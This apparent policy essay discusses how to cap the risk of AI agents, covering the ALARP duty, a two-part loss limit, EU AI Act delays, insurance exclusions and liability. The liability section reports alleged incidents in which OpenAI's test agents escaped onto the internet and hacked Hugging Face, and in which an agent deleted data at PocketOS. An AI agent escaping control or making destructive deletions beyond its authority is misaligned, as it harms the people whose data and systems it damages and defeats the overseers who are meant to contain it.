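The two countries differ less than the gap between the columns suggests. The Dutch figures guide planning decisions, while the British figures are an outer limit, and a British operator that meets the limit must still reduce the risk.

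How much further an employer must reduce a risk depends on the rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule goes back to a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Parliament put the duty into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which also requires an accused employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

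This rule is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose the booking company keeps its delay and still expects to lose $5,000 a year, and a second set of backups would prevent that loss for $12,000 a year. An ordinary comparison would reject the backups. If "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit, the company would have to buy them, because they cost less than the $15,000 threshold. The law sets no fixed multiple, though British guidance on nuclear plants has used figures from about 2 for low risks to 10 for high ones. The 1974 Act protects people's health and safety, not their records, so for most agents the rule can serve only as a model.

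### A two-part limit for an AI deployer

An AI deployer could write a limit of the same kind, with separate parts for losses it can make good and losses it can't. For the booking company, the limit might be

expected recoverable loss per year ≤ $30,000

chance per year of permanently losing the records of *N* or more rental firms ≤ 0.01 ÷ *N*²

The first part is a budget, which the company can exceed in a bad year and make up for in a good one. The second is a ceiling, which the company may not exceed however much money the agent saves. The ceiling allows a 1% chance a year of losing one firm's records, but only a one-in-a-million chance of losing all 100.

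The company needs a separate ceiling because a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $20 million adds only $20,000 to the expected loss, which fits within the $30,000 budget.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 deletions a year, any of which could erase everything. To meet the ceiling, it could wrongly erase everything at most once in a billion deletions. By the rule of three, the company would need three billion trials without such an error to show this. Without the delay, the risk would be 10,000 times the ceiling.

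If the company gives the agent a credential that opens only one firm's records at a time, the highest acceptable chance of a wrong deletion is 1% a year, or one in 100,000 deletions. If staff also miss at most one wrong deletion in 100 during the two-day delay, the agent can be allowed to make up to one wrong deletion in 1,000. About 3,000 trials of the agent and 300 of the staff, all without an error, could support both figures, provided the agent and the staff fail independently.

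No practical amount of testing could justify the broad credential, so the ceiling pushes the company towards granting less authority. But the numbers in the limit are a matter of choice, and a company that bears a tenth of the loss shouldn't choose them alone.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a general external limit on AI deployments. It bans some uses of AI and, among those it allows, puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The category also covers several uses of AI in hiring and lending, and some products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, if they contain AI safety components.

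The company that supplies a high-risk system must identify its risks, test it, make it log its actions, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. The supplier must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious danger.

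None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Safety components of machinery | By 2 August 2028, through separate machinery rules |
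| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

EU lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard on quality management.

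The exemption for existing systems could last a long time. If a supplier sells one unit of a pump controller before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. A new AI model might count as a significant change in design, so a supplier could have a reason to keep an older model that makes more mistakes.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves performance, convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI system that saves electricity by adjusting a water pump would still count if a wrong command could poison people or cause a flood. An operator could perhaps argue that an independent protective system removes the danger, so the AI system should not be labelled high-risk. If regulators accepted that argument, operators would have a legal incentive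 to limit the AI system's authority.

A supplier has to meet the Act's duties before selling the system. But the Act sets no maximum loss or authority, and it leaves the supplier to judge what risk is acceptable. It also leaves out most of the agents that have caused trouble so far. For example, the high-risk list does not include a coding agent with a token for a car rental database or an agent that issues refunds.

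### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers can demand precautions before a loss as well as pay after one. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because explosions were common.

The booking company shows how this could work for AI. An insurer that covered the whole $20 million would expect to pay out $200,000 a year if the company dropped its delay and very little if the company kept it, and would set the premium accordingly. Dropping the delay would save the company $50,000 a year but add roughly $200,000 to its premium, so the company would be roughly $150,000 a year better off keeping it. The insurer would have to check that the delay was in place.

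When a policy covers AI losses without mentioning them, at the same price for everyone, a company pays nothing extra for the risk it creates. Insurers are now removing this silent cover, and the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* raises the possibility that it is ending. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for other business policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. Most insured companies had not checked their cover.

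In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects the new exclusions to lead to disputes over coverage. For example, if an employee approves a deletion that an agent proposed, the insurer can blame the agent and the company can blame the employee.

Even without an AI exclusion, general liability and cyber insurance might both fail to cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS. General liability insurance often excludes lost electronic data. Cyber insurance often pays for unauthorised access, but an agent with a valid token may count as authorised. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers spent years defining a hack and now face new questions because of agents.

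Some insurance specifically covers AI failures, but its terms determine which ones. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Cover that pays only when average performance falls would suit a company whose chatbot's accuracy slips from 95% to 85%. It would suit the booking company badly, because an agent can perform as well as expected for years and then erase everything in a single error.

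Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would therefore lose money if its blocking failed. But it had just raised $10 million, half of what the booking company's worst mistake would cost, so it would need backing from larger insurers to cover such a loss.

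Larger insurers have reason to be cautious, because customers who share a model could all claim at once. If each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million, but one faulty update to a model they all use could cost it $1 billion. Insurers also have little data on how often agents fail per task, so they can't easily set premiums.

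An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, or with the deployer's customers if the deployer can't pay. This may make a solvent company more careful, but it doesn't limit what an agent may do, so the possible loss is still $18 million.

### Who pays when an agent does damage

Courts have so far been reluctant to treat an AI system as separate from the company that uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

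The deployer may try to recover the money from the model's supplier, but software contracts often limit such claims to the past year's fees. If the booking company pays $2,000 a month for its agent, it would get back at most $24,000 under such a limit.

People outside the contract may also have a claim. Under a revised EU directive, makers of software, including AI, will be liable for defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, even if they were not negligent. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so the rental firms could not use it to recover the value of their lost bookings.

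A more basic weakness of liability is that a defendant cannot pay more than it has, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. If a court ordered the booking company to pay the full $20 million, the company would still lose only $2 million, so it would have the same incentive to drop the delay. Liability works best when the deployer is rich compared with the damage its agent can do, which means the margin of safety is already thick.

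California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after agents that the company was testing escaped onto the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

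Unlike the ordinary errors at PocketOS, this case involved hundreds of agents over two and a half days. But the people exposed to the risk again had no say in how much authority the agents could gain.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two older laws. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, repayment of money obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations.

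If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can arrive at much higher counts. In 2020 a California judge found about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh and imposed a $344 million penalty, which an appeal court later reduced to $302 million. The penalty would depend on the number of violations, not on how much damage the agents did or could have done.

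Those payments would come after the harm. The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, which could limit its future tests in advance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

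### The case against strict limits

Complying with strict outside limits can be expensive, especially for small firms. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the European Commission estimates that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A national grid operator would hardly notice this, but a small firm whose AI system saves €20,000 a year would lose one to two years of savings, perhaps to control a much smaller risk. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment postponed the problem without solving it.

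Limits can also keep out a system that is safer than what it would replace. If staff wrongly delete one record in 2,000 and an agent wrongly deletes one in 10,000, then at 100,000 deletions a year the staff make 50 mistakes and the agent makes ten. A rule that keeps the agent out for a year causes 40 extra wrong deletions. This is a good argument against banning the agent, but a weaker one against capping it, because the booking company can use the agent and keep its two-day delay.

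Rules about technology also age quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the last high-risk duties will start in 2028. When EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they listed "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies that their other technical categories did not cover. A limit on losses should last longer, since a $20,000 cap means the same thing whichever model is used. The British duty has lasted since 1974 partly because it names no particular safeguard. Under that duty, more employers have to adopt a precaution as its price falls.

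Limits can scale with exposure, which is the best reply to the complaint about cost. Frequency-consequence curves already scale this way, as do the capital and credit limits that brokers must check before each order. For AI, one sensible dividing line is the deployer's ability to pay. Liability alone may give a company enough reason to be careful if it could compensate everyone harmed by its agent's worst mistake. A company that could not would have to buy insurance for the difference or accept a limit enforced outside the model.

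The booking company could then choose how much regulation it faces by choosing which records its credential opens. If the credential opens every firm's records, the company's worst mistake would cost ten times what it owns. Limiting the credential to a single firm's records would reduce that cost to about $200,000, which the company could pay from its own funds, and it would need no further approval.

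Such a rule would not cover the risks of a shared model. If 1,000 companies used the same model and each had $200,000 at stake, none would exceed the threshold, but together they could lose $200 million. A regulator would therefore have to examine the model's supplier as well.
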